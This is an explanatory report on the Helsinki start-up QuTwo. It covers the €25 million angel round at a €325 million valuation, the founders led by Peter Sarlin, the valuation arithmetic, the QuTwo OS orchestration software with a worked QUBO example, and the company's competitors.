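# QuTwo's €25 million angel round at a €325 million valuation

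## What is QuTwo and who founded it?

QuTwo, a software company in Helsinki, announced on 6 May 2026 that it had raised €25 million from individual investors at a €325 million valuation. It had launched publicly three months earlier.

QuTwo (the press mostly writes "Qutwo") sells artificial intelligence and optimisation software to large companies. Its main product, QuTwo OS, is an orchestration layer, meaning software that sends each part of a user's task to one of several kinds of hardware. For now the hardware is ordinary chips, but the founders expect to add quantum computers later. The Next Web's *Peter Sarlin's Qutwo hits $380m valuation in an angel round* (2026) called the price striking and named the founder, Peter Sarlin, as the reason the round happened.

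### Classical, quantum, hybrid and quantum-inspired computing

Almost every computer in use is classical, meaning that it stores information as bits, each either 0 or 1. It processes those bits on chips such as the CPU, which runs a few streams of instructions very fast, or the GPU, which does thousands of simple calculations at once and therefore does most of the computation in modern AI.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A qubit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, described by two numbers called amplitudes. The squared size of each amplitude gives the chance that a measurement will produce the corresponding value. Qubits can also be entangled, which means that their separate states don't fully describe the group. To describe *n* entangled qubits in full, a classical machine has to store 2ⁿ amplitudes. That is about a billion numbers for 30 qubits, which a good workstation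 can hold in memory, and about a quadrillion for 50 qubits, which take up some 18 petabytes.

The Quantum Insider's *BlueQubit Raises $10 Million* describes the promise of quantum computing in the usual way, as a capacity to handle information far beyond the reach of conventional systems. But measuring *n* qubits yields only *n* ordinary bits, so a quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to do this only for some problems. Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does a task better, faster or more cheaply than the best classical method.

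Hybrid computing splits one task between classical chips and a quantum processor. *When one computing method is not enough* (Kutilainen, 2026), an article from Finland's national computing centre CSC, describes a supercomputer, AI and a quantum computer working together on problems none of them could tackle alone. In one common arrangement, the classical computer chooses settings for a short quantum program, the quantum processor runs it many times, and the classical computer uses the measurements to choose better ones. This repeats until the answer stops improving.

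Quantum-inspired computing runs methods from quantum physics or quantum algorithms on classical chips in ordinary data centres, so it needs no quantum computer. According to Quantum Computing Report (2026), QuTwo uses processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Google in this way to simulate quantum behaviour for optimisation and modelling. Exact simulation becomes impractical at around 50 qubits, so such methods rely on shortcuts, such as storing only the part of a quantum state that matters for the answer.

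### Angels, venture funds and valuations

QuTwo sold its new shares to angels, who are people investing their own money in young companies. They include several founders of well-known European technology companies. A venture fund instead invests money it collects from others, such as pension funds and endowments, usually in return for a board seat and a say in later decisions.

A valuation is the price of one share in the latest sale multiplied by the number of shares in existence. AI World gives QuTwo's €325 million valuation as a post-money figure, which includes the new cash. The angels together therefore bought 25/325 of the company, or about 7.7 per cent, and the company's implied value before their investment was €300 million. The €325 million valuation is based on the price the angels paid for this stake, extended to all of the company's shares.

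### Silo AI

Sarlin was born in Turku in 1986 and earned a doctorate there, specialising in machine learning. He was a professor at the Hanken School of Economics from 2014 to 2022 and has been a professor of practice at Aalto University since. These dates come from *Prof Dr Peter Sarlin* (2026), a CV that the German online fashion retailer Zalando published when it nominated him to its supervisory board.

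Sarlin co-founded Silo AI in Helsinki in 2017. Tero Ojanperä was its first chief executive and swapped posts with Sarlin after a year and a half, according to Silo AI's *Ojanperä becomes Chairman and Sarlin steps in as CEO*. The company built machine-learning systems for clients and had done more than 50 AI projects by then. Aalto University's *Aalto Founder Talks #6* describes it as "bootstrapped for years", meaning that it grew without relying on outside investors.

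Silo AI's customers included the insurer Allianz, Philips, Rolls-Royce and Unilever. It also built Poro and Viking, multilingual large language models that anyone can download, on hardware from the American chipmaker AMD. AMD announced on 10 July 2024 that it would buy Silo AI, and on 12 August AMD (2024) reported that it had completed the purchase for about $665 million in cash. The same statement lists Nvidia's dominance of the graphics processor market among the risks to AMD's business. That dominance made Silo AI's team clearly valuable to AMD, because the team had already trained large models on AMD's chips and could help AMD's customers do the same.

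Two incorrect figures for Silo AI's sale price are in circulation. The Quantum Insider's *After $655 Million Exit, Silo AI Founder Leads Quantum Startup Launch* gives $655 million in its headline and opening, but the correct $665 million further down. The Aalto event page has the right number in the wrong currency, €665 million. At the August 2024 exchange rate, the price was a little over €600 million.

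The sale of Silo AI is good evidence that Sarlin can assemble a large team of AI specialists, find blue-chip customers for its work, and sell the resulting company for cash. It is weaker evidence that QuTwo OS will succeed as a product, because Silo AI made its name, at least in its early years, with projects for individual clients.

Sarlin stayed at Silo AI after the sale. His curriculum vitae lists him there from 2017 to 2026 and as founder and chairperson of QuTwo and NestAI from 2025, so he set up both new companies while still at AMD. Business Finland's *NestAI's develops physical AI for unmanned systems* lists him as both chairman of NestAI and chief executive of AMD Silo AI.

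### PostScriptum and NestAI

Both new companies began inside PostScriptum, Sarlin's family office. A family office manages the wealth of one person or family, but PostScriptum also starts companies. Tech.eu's *PostScriptum launches NestAI to build Europe's next tech frontier* (2025) lists ten of its holdings, including the Swedish app-building service Lovable; Prior Labs, a German developer of AI models for tables of data; and Legora, a legal AI company whose Max Junestrand later became one of QuTwo's angel investors. Another is QMill, a Finnish developer of algorithms for near-future quantum computers, so Sarlin had money in quantum software before QuTwo launched. A related charity, Foundation PS, has funded 13 professorships at Finnish universities.

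NestAI launched publicly in September 2025 with nearly 50 scientists and engineers, about 20 of them from a team with an Intel background, and planned to reach 100 within six months. It works on robotics and unmanned vehicles for logistics, inspection, surveillance and defence. Sarlin chairs both NestAI and QuTwo, which affects how much time he can give each.

He also indirectly held a majority stake in QuTwo, at least until just before the round, according to Zalando's *Invitation to the annual general meeting* (2026), a legal notice to shareholders.

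### The other founders and the board

Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin's AI startup Qutwo hits €325M valuation months after launch* names two co-founders, including Kaj-Mikael Björk, who also co-founded Silo AI with Sarlin. The University of Turku's *Kaj-Mikael Björk* page lists him as professor of practice in computing, with 2026 publications on the use of AI in small firms and on scaling up a machine-learning method.

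Kuan Yen Tan brings the quantum hardware experience. He co-founded IQM, a company in Espoo, next to Helsinki, which IQM (2026) describes as a maker of complete superconducting quantum computers. Their qubits are electrical circuits cooled almost to absolute zero, where current flows without resistance. IQM began as a spin-out from Aalto University and VTT, Finland's state research centre, according to Aalto University's *What if quantum computing could cut all car pollution?*. QuTwo doesn't build these machines, so Tan's knowledge mainly helps it judge what other companies' hardware can do and write software for that hardware.

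Sarlin chairs QuTwo's board, which includes Pekka Lundmark, a former chief executive of Nokia, according to Quantum Computing Report. Lundmark has run a large company, so he knows the kind of buyer QuTwo is trying to reach.

### From launch to November 2026

- 2025: Sarlin founds QuTwo within PostScriptum.
- 5 February 2026: the company launches in public. Quantum Zeitgeist's *PostScriptum Launches Qutwo* reports first customers in financial services, energy, logistics and e-commerce.
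- 30 March 2026: Zalando (2026) nominates Sarlin to its supervisory board and mentions that it is already working with QuTwo.
- 6 May 2026: QuTwo announces the angel round and a staff of more than 50 scientists and engineers.
- 12 May 2026: shareholders elect Sarlin to the supervisory board of a company that is also his customer, as Zalando (2026) reports.
- July 2026: Global Finance's *OP and Qutwo Debut Quantum Computing Partnership* (2026) covers a joint research unit with OP Pohjola, a Finnish banking and insurance group.
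- 2026, month unknown: QuTwo begins work with the forest-industry company Metsä Group, according to the company directory ChemXplore's *Qutwo*.
- November 2026: QuTwo is recruiting in Helsinki and Stockholm, and looking for a salesperson for new markets in Munich, Berlin or Paris.

The latest company-wide staff figure is more than 50, from May. Global Finance's figure of 60 specialists is the planned size of the joint unit with OP Pohjola, not QuTwo's headcount.

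### Who is chief executive?

Global Finance calls Sarlin the chief executive, but documents closer to him use other titles. Zalando's invitation, his curriculum vitae and both of Zalando's press releases call him founder or chairperson of the board. Slush's *Peter Sarlin*, a speaker page for the Helsinki start-up conference, lists him as "Founder & Executive Chairman". An executive chairman leads the board and helps run the business, so an outside journalist could easily mistake one for a chief executive. Global Finance is also imprecise about the company, calling QuTwo a "fintech" and saying Sarlin owns it, while the legal notice says he has a majority stake.

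Executive chairman is therefore the safer title. It is unclear whether anyone else is chief executive. Finnish law does not require a private limited company to have a managing director, so QuTwo may not have one.

### Why it calls itself an AI company

QuTwo calls itself "a European AI lab for the quantum era" rather than a quantum company, although its team includes a founder of IQM and its name plays on "quantum". Sarlin explained why to the German business newspaper Handelsblatt at the launch, in comments summarised by The Quantum Insider. He said the great change in AI over the past decade came from far more efficient computing power, as GPUs took over from CPUs, and not from new algorithms alone. Quantum processors could be the next such change, but he expects a gradual one, with classical and quantum machines used side by side for years. A company that sells AI has something to sell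 throughout that period and can change the underlying hardware as better hardware arrives, whereas a company that sells only quantum computing has to wait.

The comparison with GPUs is only partly right. A GPU does the same arithmetic as a CPU, but much more of it at once, so engineers could move existing AI methods to GPUs without changing their logic. A quantum processor performs different operations and helps with only some problems, and customers have to reformulate a problem before they can run it on one. These differences support the case for software that identifies which work is worth moving, but they are also a reason to doubt that work will move to quantum machines on anything like the scale that AI moved to GPUs.

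QuTwo's business so far fits the AI label. In its legal notice, Zalando describes what it buys from QuTwo as consultancy and advisory services on artificial intelligence, with no mention of quantum computing. QuTwo is also developing Miles, an open-source tool for reinforcement learning, which improves an AI model after its initial training by rewarding good outputs. On its careers page, QuTwo promises "to make quantum computing real" and mentions proprietary quantum algorithms. But of the four specific jobs listed there in November 2026, two were in sales, one was for an engineer to make AI models smaller, and one was for an architect of systems that run large language models.

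## What were the terms of the round, and why did venture funds have no part in it?

QuTwo sold €25 million of shares to a group of wealthy individuals, most of them founders or professional investors. Krogerus, the law firm that advised QuTwo on the sale, confirms that the company raised this amount from angels at a €325 million valuation. In dollars, that was about $29 million at a valuation of $382 million, which some headlines rounded to "$380m".

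The round was announced on 6 May 2026, but QuTwo hasn't disclosed when the investors agreed the price or paid. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Qutwo Secures €25M Angel Round at €325M Valuation* puts the round two months after the launch, while the announcement came three months after the launch. Either the parties settled the deal in April or the outlet's figure is imprecise.

Laoun (2026), in *Finnish startup Qutwo raises €25m to bridge AI and quantum computing*, says the money is for scaling up the platform, hiring more technical staff and getting the optimisation software to early customers faster. That fits a sale of new shares, where the cash goes to the company. If Sarlin or another owner had sold existing shares, the cash would have gone to the seller, but no account of the round mentions such a sale.

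### The investors

Laoun names five of the angels, and Quantum Computing Report (2026) adds Niklas Zennström. The names of Miki Kuusi, Nico Rosberg and Chad Edwards come from the start-up database VCBacked, a weaker source than the others.

- Yuri Milner founded the investment firm DST Global and was an early backer of Facebook.
- Xavier Niel founded Iliad, the French telecoms group behind the Free network.
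- Niklas Zennström co-founded Skype and later set up Atomico, a London venture firm.
- Dieter Schwarz owns Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind Lidl and Kaufland. Tech.eu mentions the group's owners without naming him.
- Ilkka Paananen co-founded Supercell, the Helsinki studio that makes the mobile game *Clash of Clans*.
- Miki Kuusi co-founded Wolt, a Helsinki food delivery company that now belongs to DoorDash.
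- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.
- Max Junestrand runs the legal AI company Legora.
- Nico Rosberg won the Formula One championship in 2016 and now invests in start-ups.
- Chad Edwards is probably the Quantinuum founder whom QuTwo mentions without naming. Quantinuum builds quantum computers.

QuTwo's job advertisement *Lead/Principal Platform Architect* also lists founders of the database company MySQL and of IQM among the company's backers. Kuan Yen Tan co-founded both IQM and QuTwo, so it is unclear whether the IQM backer is a new investor or Tan himself. The advertisement also mentions European family offices, which are organisations with their own staff, so "angel round" is a slightly loose description. QuTwo calls the deal "Europe's largest angel round", which is hard to check because private investors don't have to publish what they put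 into a company.

None of the companies in the list is known to have bought shares. Zennström's investment doesn't make Atomico a shareholder, and investments by the Index Ventures co-founders whom Tech.eu mentions don't make Index Ventures one. Several of these angels are venture capitalists by profession, and QuTwo describes some of them as "Midas-listed", after the *Forbes* ranking of the most successful venture investors. They invested their own money, and no venture funds took part.

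Tech Jack Solutions' *Silo AI Co-Founder Raises Reported €25M Seed to Build AI-Quantum Interface Software* instead describes a seed round led by PostScriptum, Sarlin's family office, citing Tech Funding News. If true, this would matter because Sarlin would have helped set the price as both founder and investor. The claim is probably a mix-up with PostScriptum's role in starting the company. Tech Jack Solutions warns that it relied on a single report, and Krogerus, which worked on the deal, mentions no lead investor. Still, QuTwo hasn't said whether PostScriptum invested alongside the angels.

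### Was the company worth €300 million or €325 million before the round?

The angels' 7.7 per cent stake and the €300 million starting value both assume that the €325 million valuation includes the €25 million raised (post-money). If it excludes that money (pre-money), the stake is about 7.1 per cent and the starting value is €325 million.

| | If €325m is post-money | If €325m is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
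| Value before the round | €300m | €325m |
| Value after the round | €325m | €350m |
| Angels' share | 25/325, or 7.7% | 25/350, or 7.1% |

The first column is very likely right. Laoun uses the term "post-money", and so does AI World's *Qutwo lands €25M angel round to bridge AI and quantum compute* (2026), which lists QuTwo among its sources. The company's own announcement, as quoted by Pulse 2.0, is less specific, with only the phrase "an angel round at a €325M valuation".

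The Finnish trade register could show whether the €325 million valuation is pre-money or post-money. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), which keeps the register, sells company extracts through an online service, PRH's *Company search in Virre*, and an extract gives the number of shares. If the valuation is post-money, the new shares are one-thirteenth of the total after the round, so the share count should have risen by 8.3 per cent. If it is pre-money, they are one-fourteenth of the total, and the count should have risen by 7.7 per cent. This test works only if QuTwo issued no other shares around the same time.

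The size of the angels' stake depends on whether the €325 million valuation includes employee options. QuTwo offers all staff the chance to become co-owners through an option programme, which gives them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Investors often count options as existing shares when they work out a valuation. If the valuation did so here, and options made up, for example, 10 per cent of the total, the angels would hold about 8.5 per cent of today's shares, falling to 7.7 per cent once staff had used all their options. If the valuation left options out, the angels would start at 7.7 per cent and fall to about 7 per cent once staff had used the same number of options. QuTwo hasn't published the size of the programme.

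### How €25 million of shares becomes a €325 million company

QuTwo's share count isn't in any of the reports, so this example uses an invented one. The founders and other early owners hold 1.2 million shares, and the company and the angels agree on a price of €250 a share. The company creates 100,000 new shares, and the angels pay €25 million for them. There are now 1.3 million shares, worth €325 million at €250 each.

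Investors paid only €25 million. The other €300 million of the valuation comes from 1.2 million existing shares, which nobody bought in the round. QuTwo can't spend that €300 million, and Sarlin couldn't turn his part of it into cash without finding buyers for his shares.

The €325 million valuation isn't a market price either. On a stock exchange, many people trade the same share, and owners who think the price is too high can push it down by selling. QuTwo made one sale to people it had invited. Anyone who thought the company was worth €100 million could decline, but that didn't affect the price. The sale shows that a group of investors would pay €250 each for 100,000 shares, but it is unknown whether anyone would pay as much for the other 1.2 million.

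The multiplication also works only if old and new shares are alike, and in start-ups they often aren't. Investors commonly ask for preference shares, which return their money before other owners receive anything if the company is sold. If QuTwo were sold for €100 million, angels with ordinary shares would receive one-thirteenth, about €7.7 million, and lose more than two-thirds of their money. With a standard preference, they would take their €25 million first and the other owners would share the remaining €75 million. The preference pays more at any sale price below €325 million, so new shares that carry one are worth more than old shares that don't, and valuing every share at the new price would overstate what the company is worth.

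### What QuTwo hasn't disclosed

QuTwo hasn't said whether the angels bought ordinary or preference shares, how much each invested, or whether any received rights to board seats. It also hasn't named a lead investor, who would negotiate the price and terms that the others accept.

Some of this information is public. Under Finnish law, all shares carry equal rights unless the articles of association, which are public, say otherwise. Anyone may also inspect a private company's list of shareholders at its head office, although rich investors often buy through holding companies with unfamiliar names. A shareholders' agreement, however, is a private contract, and it can include preferences, vetoes and board seats that don't appear in any register.

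Without such an agreement the angels have very little power. Finnish law lets holders of a tenth of a company's shares call a general meeting or demand a minimum dividend, but the angels together hold less than a tenth. Blocking a change to the articles takes more than a third of the votes. If Sarlin's indirect majority stake was above 54.2 per cent before the round, he still has more than half the shares, even if he bought none of the new ones.

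### Why Sarlin went to angels

TechCrunch's report of 6 May gives Sarlin's own reasons for avoiding venture funds and strategic investors, meaning companies that buy a stake partly to help their own business. He wanted to keep control, to have owners who could wait five to ten years, and to bring in people who could introduce QuTwo to large European companies.

The time horizon is a sound reason for a company that is waiting for hardware to avoid venture funds. A fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years. One that bought into QuTwo in the fund's third year would have about seven years left to sell, and would start pressing for a sale or stock market listing well before the end. If useful quantum computers took eight years to arrive, that pressure would come at a bad time, before the hardware was ready. Individual investors have no such deadline. Funds can extend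 their lives or sell to other funds, though, so the horizon is as much a reason to choose a fund carefully as to refuse them all.

A venture fund investing €25 million at the same price would own the same 7.7 per cent as the angels, but it could have more control, because venture contracts often let funds veto decisions such as selling the company or issuing more shares. The Next Web suggests that Sarlin chose angels to avoid those conditions while still getting a public price for the company. That is the outlet's inference, but it agrees with what Sarlin told TechCrunch. He could also be selective about investors because he had a family office and the proceeds of one large sale.

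Sarlin made a similar choice at Silo AI, which stayed bootstrapped for years. According to TechCrunch, he refused to turn that company into "Europe's OpenAI". Training models to compete with OpenAI's would have taken far more money than Silo AI could earn from client projects, and the investors supplying it would have expected a say in how the company was run. The precedent is only partly useful for QuTwo, because clients paid for Silo AI's work throughout, while part of QuTwo's plan depends on machines that aren't ready.

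QuTwo OS is supposed to pick the best hardware for each task, and the job advertisement lists IBM, IQM, IonQ, D-Wave and Quantinuum among the suppliers it should work with. If one of those suppliers became a strategic investor with a large stake, customers would have reason to doubt the software's choices. Raising money from angels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because founders of IQM and Quantinuum are among the backers.

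The investors could provide useful introductions. Schwarz Group runs thousands of shops and has the warehouses, deliveries and staff rotas that optimisation software is meant for. But a contract that came through a shareholder would be weaker evidence of demand than one won from a company with no such connection, and anyone counting QuTwo's customers later will need to distinguish the two.

### What a lead fund would have added

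A fund that leads a round usually spends weeks calling customers, reading contracts, having specialists examine the technology and arguing about the price, knowing that its own investors will judge it on the result. No one is known to have done this at QuTwo. Milner, Niel and Zennström are well able to judge a start-up, but they may have had little reason to spend the time. If 50 people had shared the round equally, each would have paid €500,000 for about 0.15 per cent of the company, too small an investment for a billionaire to justify a month's work.

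Two other things make the price less reliable as an independent judgment of QuTwo's value. According to a company representative cited by Quantum Zeitgeist, many of the backers also see the investment as a strategic commitment to developing the next generation of AI in Europe. People who want that outcome for its own sake may accept a higher price than people who only want a return. Some of the investors also already have business ties with Sarlin. PostScriptum holds a stake in Legora, and Legora's Junestrand now holds one in QuTwo. Such ties are common among founders, and there is nothing improper in them.

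Without venture funds, QuTwo also loses a likely source of money for later rounds. Venture funds commonly reserve a large part of their capital for companies they have already backed, so a start-up that runs short can ask them first. Angels don't keep such reserves. QuTwo's angels could afford to fund many more rounds, but it is uncertain whether they would.

QuTwo may need more money from investors. It had more than 50 scientists and engineers in May. If each costs €120,000 a year, a rough guess that includes taxes and overheads, the payroll is about €6 million a year and the €25 million would last a little over four years without any income. Hiring and computing costs would shorten that time, and revenue would lengthen it. Four years is less than the shortest horizon Sarlin gave, so QuTwo will have to cover a good part of its costs from revenue or sell more shares before then. If it sells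 shares, the next investors will set a new valuation. A lead venture fund with reserves would have been the natural buyer to support the price if that valuation fell below €325 million.

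## What does QuTwo's software do?

QuTwo OS is meant to take a planning problem from a large company, turn it into mathematics, solve it on whichever hardware suits it and return a usable result, such as a delivery schedule. After the May round, QuTwo was still looking for people to design the system's core and find its first paying customer. Meanwhile, it was selling long joint projects in which its engineers work alongside the customer's.

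### From company data to a plan

QuTwo lists the parts of the system on its careers page, and Laoun explains how several of them fit together. A task goes through five stages:

1. The software reads data from the customer's existing systems.
2. Someone expresses the business problem as mathematics. Each decision becomes a variable, and a formula gives every possible plan a score.
3. The system selects a method for finding the plan with the best score.
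4. The chosen method runs on GPUs, on a simulator or on a quantum processor. A simulator is an ordinary program that calculates what a quantum computer would do, and QuTwo builds its own for GPUs.
5. The software turns the answer into a schedule, an allocation plan or a comparison of scenarios, and monitors the system while it runs.

QuTwo's staff do at least part of the second stage themselves. The company has advertised two jobs, *Optimization Scientist/Engineer* and *AI Scientist*, for people who can translate business problems into mathematical models. This work takes skill and differs from customer to customer, which limits how cheaply QuTwo can add customers.

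Accounts of the third stage differ. AI World describes software that picks the most efficient path for each task, which means predicting the best method in advance. Laoun describes a system that tries several methods and compares their results. Trying several methods is safer but costs the customer more, because they pay for every method tried. Predicting the best one requires a record of which methods did well on which problems. QuTwo could combine the two approaches by testing every method on a few trial cases and using the best one from then on.

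At the launch in February, The Quantum Insider described the product differently, as software that simulates how a company's existing computing work could move to quantum machines. TechCrunch's *Before quantum computing arrives, this startup wants enterprises already running on it* describes a layer through which companies make that move, using hybrid computing in the meantime. One platform could do both, but they are different products. A company might pay once for a study of which calculations could benefit from quantum computers, but it would pay every year for software that plans its deliveries every night.

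### How finished is QuTwo OS?

Quantum Zeitgeist reported at the launch that QuTwo OS was already serving businesses in sectors from finance to logistics, but QuTwo's job advertisements suggest a less finished product. After the May round, QuTwo advertised for a *Product Lead* to take the platform "from demo to first paying customer". Around the same time, it advertised for an architect to design the core of QuTwo OS. The *Full-Stack & ML Systems Engineer* job included building, "from the ground up", the systems that deploy and monitor AI models.

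These accounts can both be true if QuTwo's first customers were paying for projects and not for the platform. QuTwo's *Deployment Strategist*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, supports that reading. It says QuTwo sells "multi-million euro design partnerships", each lasting several quarters, and wants to use the lessons from each one in QuTwo OS. QuTwo's *DevOps and MLOps Engineer* says some technical staff also divide their time between the platform and clients' AI projects. The product lead and architect jobs were no longer listed in November, so QuTwo had probably filled or dropped them, and the platform may have advanced since.

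Outsiders have little to test. QuTwo says on its careers page that its researchers publish their work and that QuTwo OS delivers "measurable results", but it names no papers and gives no measurements there. It also mentions no public manual or code for QuTwo OS on that page or in its job advertisements. In its advertisement for a *Lead R&D, Quantum and AI*, QuTwo seeks a research head who can benchmark quantum and quantum-inspired algorithms. The most useful benchmark would compare QuTwo OS with a good commercial solver on the same problems, with the same time limit and hardware budget.

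### A timber problem as a QUBO

Many quantum and quantum-inspired solvers accept problems in a form called a QUBO, short for quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation. Every decision in a QUBO is a yes or a no, and the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one decision or a pair of decisions. The following example uses invented numbers and is not QuTwo's code or its real project for Metsä Group.

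Three loads of timber, A, B and C, go to two mills, and exactly two loads must go to mill 1. Sending a load to mill 1 instead of mill 2 gains 3 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. Let A equal 1 if load A goes to mill 1 and 0 if it goes to mill 2, and treat B and C the same way. The solver looks for the lowest value of

−(3A + B + 4C) + P(A + B + C − 2)²

The first part is the total gain with a minus sign, so that a larger gain means a lower score. The second part is a penalty, which is zero when exactly two loads go to mill 1 and positive otherwise. P is a number that sets how heavy the penalty is. There are eight possible plans:

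| Loads sent to mill 1 | Gain | Score if P = 1 | Score if P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| A | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | −3 | −2 |
| A and B | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| A and C | 7 | −7 | −7 |
| B and C | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| A, B and C | 8 | −7 | −6 |

With P = 2, the best plan sends A and C to mill 1 and scores −7. With P = 1, the forbidden plan of sending all three loads ties with it, because adding B lowers the score by 1 and the penalty raises it by only 1. A solver could then return the forbidden plan, and its score would not reveal the mistake.

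To get the QUBO itself, multiply out the square. A² is the same as A, because A is either 0 or 1, so with P = 2 the formula becomes

−9A − 7B − 10C + 4AB + 4AC + 4BC + 8

The rule about mill 1 is now part of the costs instead of a separate condition. These include a cost of 4 for every pair of loads that go there together.

A very large penalty P can also keep a solver from finding the best plan. Suppose a simple solver starts with B and C at mill 1 and moves one load at a time, accepting a move only if it lowers the score. With P = 2, it can add A, which lowers the score from −5 to −6, and then remove B to reach −7. With P = 10, adding A would raise the score to 2, and removing B or C would also raise it, so the solver is stuck at −5. Better solvers sometimes accept a worse score to escape, but they need more steps when the penalties are high.

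### Which solver should get the problem?

A router has at least three options for the timber problem. An exact classical solver finds the best plan and proves that no other plan is better. A quantum-inspired solver searches for a good plan on ordinary chips, usually without proving that it is the best. A quantum processor produces candidate plans, which a classical computer then scores.

The exact solver should get this job. It can check all eight plans in well under a millisecond on a laptop, and the customer knows the answer is right. A quantum-inspired solver would probably find the same plan, but someone would first have to choose P, and it would save no noticeable time.

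A quantum processor would need one qubit for each load. The software would translate the costs into a circuit (a sequence of operations on the qubits), send it to the machine, wait for a turn and run it hundreds of times. If all went well, "A and C" would be among the most frequent results. The wait alone would take far longer than the calculation takes on a laptop, and hardware errors would add wrong plans to the results.

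The choice of solver can change as problems grow, because each extra load doubles the number of possible plans. Exact solvers can rule out whole groups of plans that cannot beat the best one found so far, but they still can't solve some problems in the time available. If a mill needs its plan by six in the morning and the exact solver would take a week, a good plan without proof that it is the best is more useful. The router could then give the problem to a quantum-inspired solver or to an ordinary approximate method, depending on which performs better in tests.

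The number of loads alone is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. The timber problem would stay easy with a million loads, because the best plan is to sort them by gain and send the top ones to mill 1. It becomes hard when the loads affect one another, for example when two share a truck or need the same drying kiln. A solver that receives only the QUBO sees weights on single loads and pairs, which hide the simple sorting problem. A good router should therefore examine the original business problem before anyone converts it to a QUBO. This is also a reason for QuTwo to handle both the mathematics and the choice of hardware.

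Qoro, which has a competing product, describes routing more concretely in its public documentation. It assigns CPUs to control and optimisation loops, GPUs to large parallel calculations, quantum processors to certain optimisation and chemistry problems, and simulators to testing. Its software is supposed to analyse a task, split it if it is too large for one machine, send the pieces to suitable hardware, run them in parallel and combine the results.

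Splitting a problem can also worsen the result. If the timber problem had 100 loads and the software divided them into two groups of 50, it would have to decide how many loads from each group could go to mill 1 before any solver started, and a bad guess would rule out the best overall plan.

A quantum processor should get a commercial task only if the problem fits on the machine and earlier tests show that the machine beats the best classical method on similar problems. Until then, sending it work is research, which a customer may have good reasons to pay for, but a router that minimises only today's cost would rarely send work there.

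### Model compression and language models

QuTwo is also building software that makes AI models smaller. QuTwo's *Senior Full-Stack Engineer* describes a product that combines tools for compressing neural networks with small, secure online services. A neural network consists largely of tables of numbers called weights. A smaller network needs less memory and can often run on cheaper chips.

The advertisement lists several standard methods:

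- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits.
- Pruning removes weights that contribute little.
- Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.

Another approach is to replace a big table with smaller ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. If multiplying a 4,096 by 256 table by a 256 by 4,096 table gives a result close enough to the original, the model can store those two tables instead, which contain about 2.1 million numbers, an eighth as many. Tensor networks extend this idea to chains or webs of small tables. They are considered quantum-inspired because they come from quantum physics.

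The Spanish company Multiverse Computing already sells CompactifAI, a compression tool based on tensor networks. The company says in *Machine Learning Engineer* that it was founded in 2019, has more than 180 employees and is the largest quantum software company in the EU. QuTwo doesn't mention tensor networks in its advertisement, so its compression product may have no quantum-inspired part.

Compression also lowers the cost of inference, or running a trained model to answer requests. QuTwo's two technical openings in November 2026 covered these two areas. Its *Senior AI Engineer* role also covers ordinary language-model work, and knowledge of quantum computing is only a bonus. QuTwo can sell this kind of work now, whatever happens to quantum hardware, but it competes with many AI companies outside quantum computing.

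### Who maintains Miles?

Quantum Computing Report is probably mistaken in saying that QuTwo is developing the reinforcement-learning tool Miles. The American start-up RadixArk maintains the well-known tool of that name, which PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) describes as RadixArk's framework.

With Miles, a language model attempts the same task several times, a program grades the attempts, and Miles adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. The updated model then produces new attempts. None of these steps needs a quantum computer. In *Miles v0.1*, Chen, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the tool to train a model with 744 billion parameters on coding tasks, using 64 Nvidia GPUs, half to generate attempts and half to update the model. The average reward rose from 0.438 to 0.556 over 100 steps, but they ran the experiment only once and don't treat the rise as a proven improvement.

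The tool is also older than QuTwo's public launch. LMSYS (2025), an AI research group, announced the tool's release in November 2025, and the code was in RadixArk's repository. PyPI's *miles rl*, the tool's page in a public library of Python software, lists InfiXAI, Ant Group and the SGLang RL Team as launch partners. *Miles v0.1* lists 12 core contributors and acknowledges many other people, but does not mention QuTwo.

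The timing may explain the mix-up. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) appeared on 5 May, the day before QuTwo's announcement, and Quantum Computing Report published its article two days later. Alternatively, QuTwo's engineers may contribute code to Miles, since anyone can, or QuTwo may be working on a different tool with the same name. Former Silo AI staff would have reason to contribute, because Miles runs on AMD chips and they have experience training models on those. But contributing code wouldn't make Miles a QuTwo product.

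### Competing products

Amazon Braket and Microsoft's Azure Quantum are cloud services that let customers use quantum computers from several makers. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Cloud* lists IQM's 54-qubit Emerald among the machines on Braket. Customers usually bring a program and choose a machine to run it. QuTwo OS is meant to start earlier, with a business problem, and it could send work to quantum computers through such a service. Amazon and Microsoft could therefore be QuTwo's suppliers as well as its rivals.

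NVIDIA CUDA-Q is a set of tools for writing programs that use CPUs, GPUs and quantum processors together. Its users are programmers, whereas QuTwo is trying to reach companies that want a finished plan. QuTwo could build its own software on CUDA-Q. It asks job applicants for experience with other programming tools, such as IBM's Qiskit and Google's Cirq, so it doesn't seem to be building everything itself.

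Classiq, based in Tel Aviv, turns a general description of a quantum algorithm into a circuit that a particular machine can run. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with the quantum architecture company ParityQC to make circuits run better on machines where only some qubits can interact directly (Classiq, 2026). The timber problem has a cost for every pair of loads, so each pair of qubits has to interact, but if the three qubits sit in a row, A and C aren't neighbours. The software has to add operations to bring them together, and each added operation brings more errors. Classiq's work is useful once someone has decided to use a quantum computer, and QuTwo OS is supposed to help with that decision.

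Haiqu makes what it calls an "Agentic Quantum Operating System", in which AI agents help research teams design experiments for quantum computers. Haiqu's press release, published by The Quantum Insider as *Haiqu Launches Agentic Quantum Operating System For Enterprise Applications R&D*, reports that the company cut the cost of a molecular simulation from $30,000 to about $25, and the time from more than nine hours to roughly 30 seconds. These figures come from Haiqu's own test and compare two ways of using a quantum computer. A customer deciding between quantum and classical computing would also need to know the cost of the best classical method.

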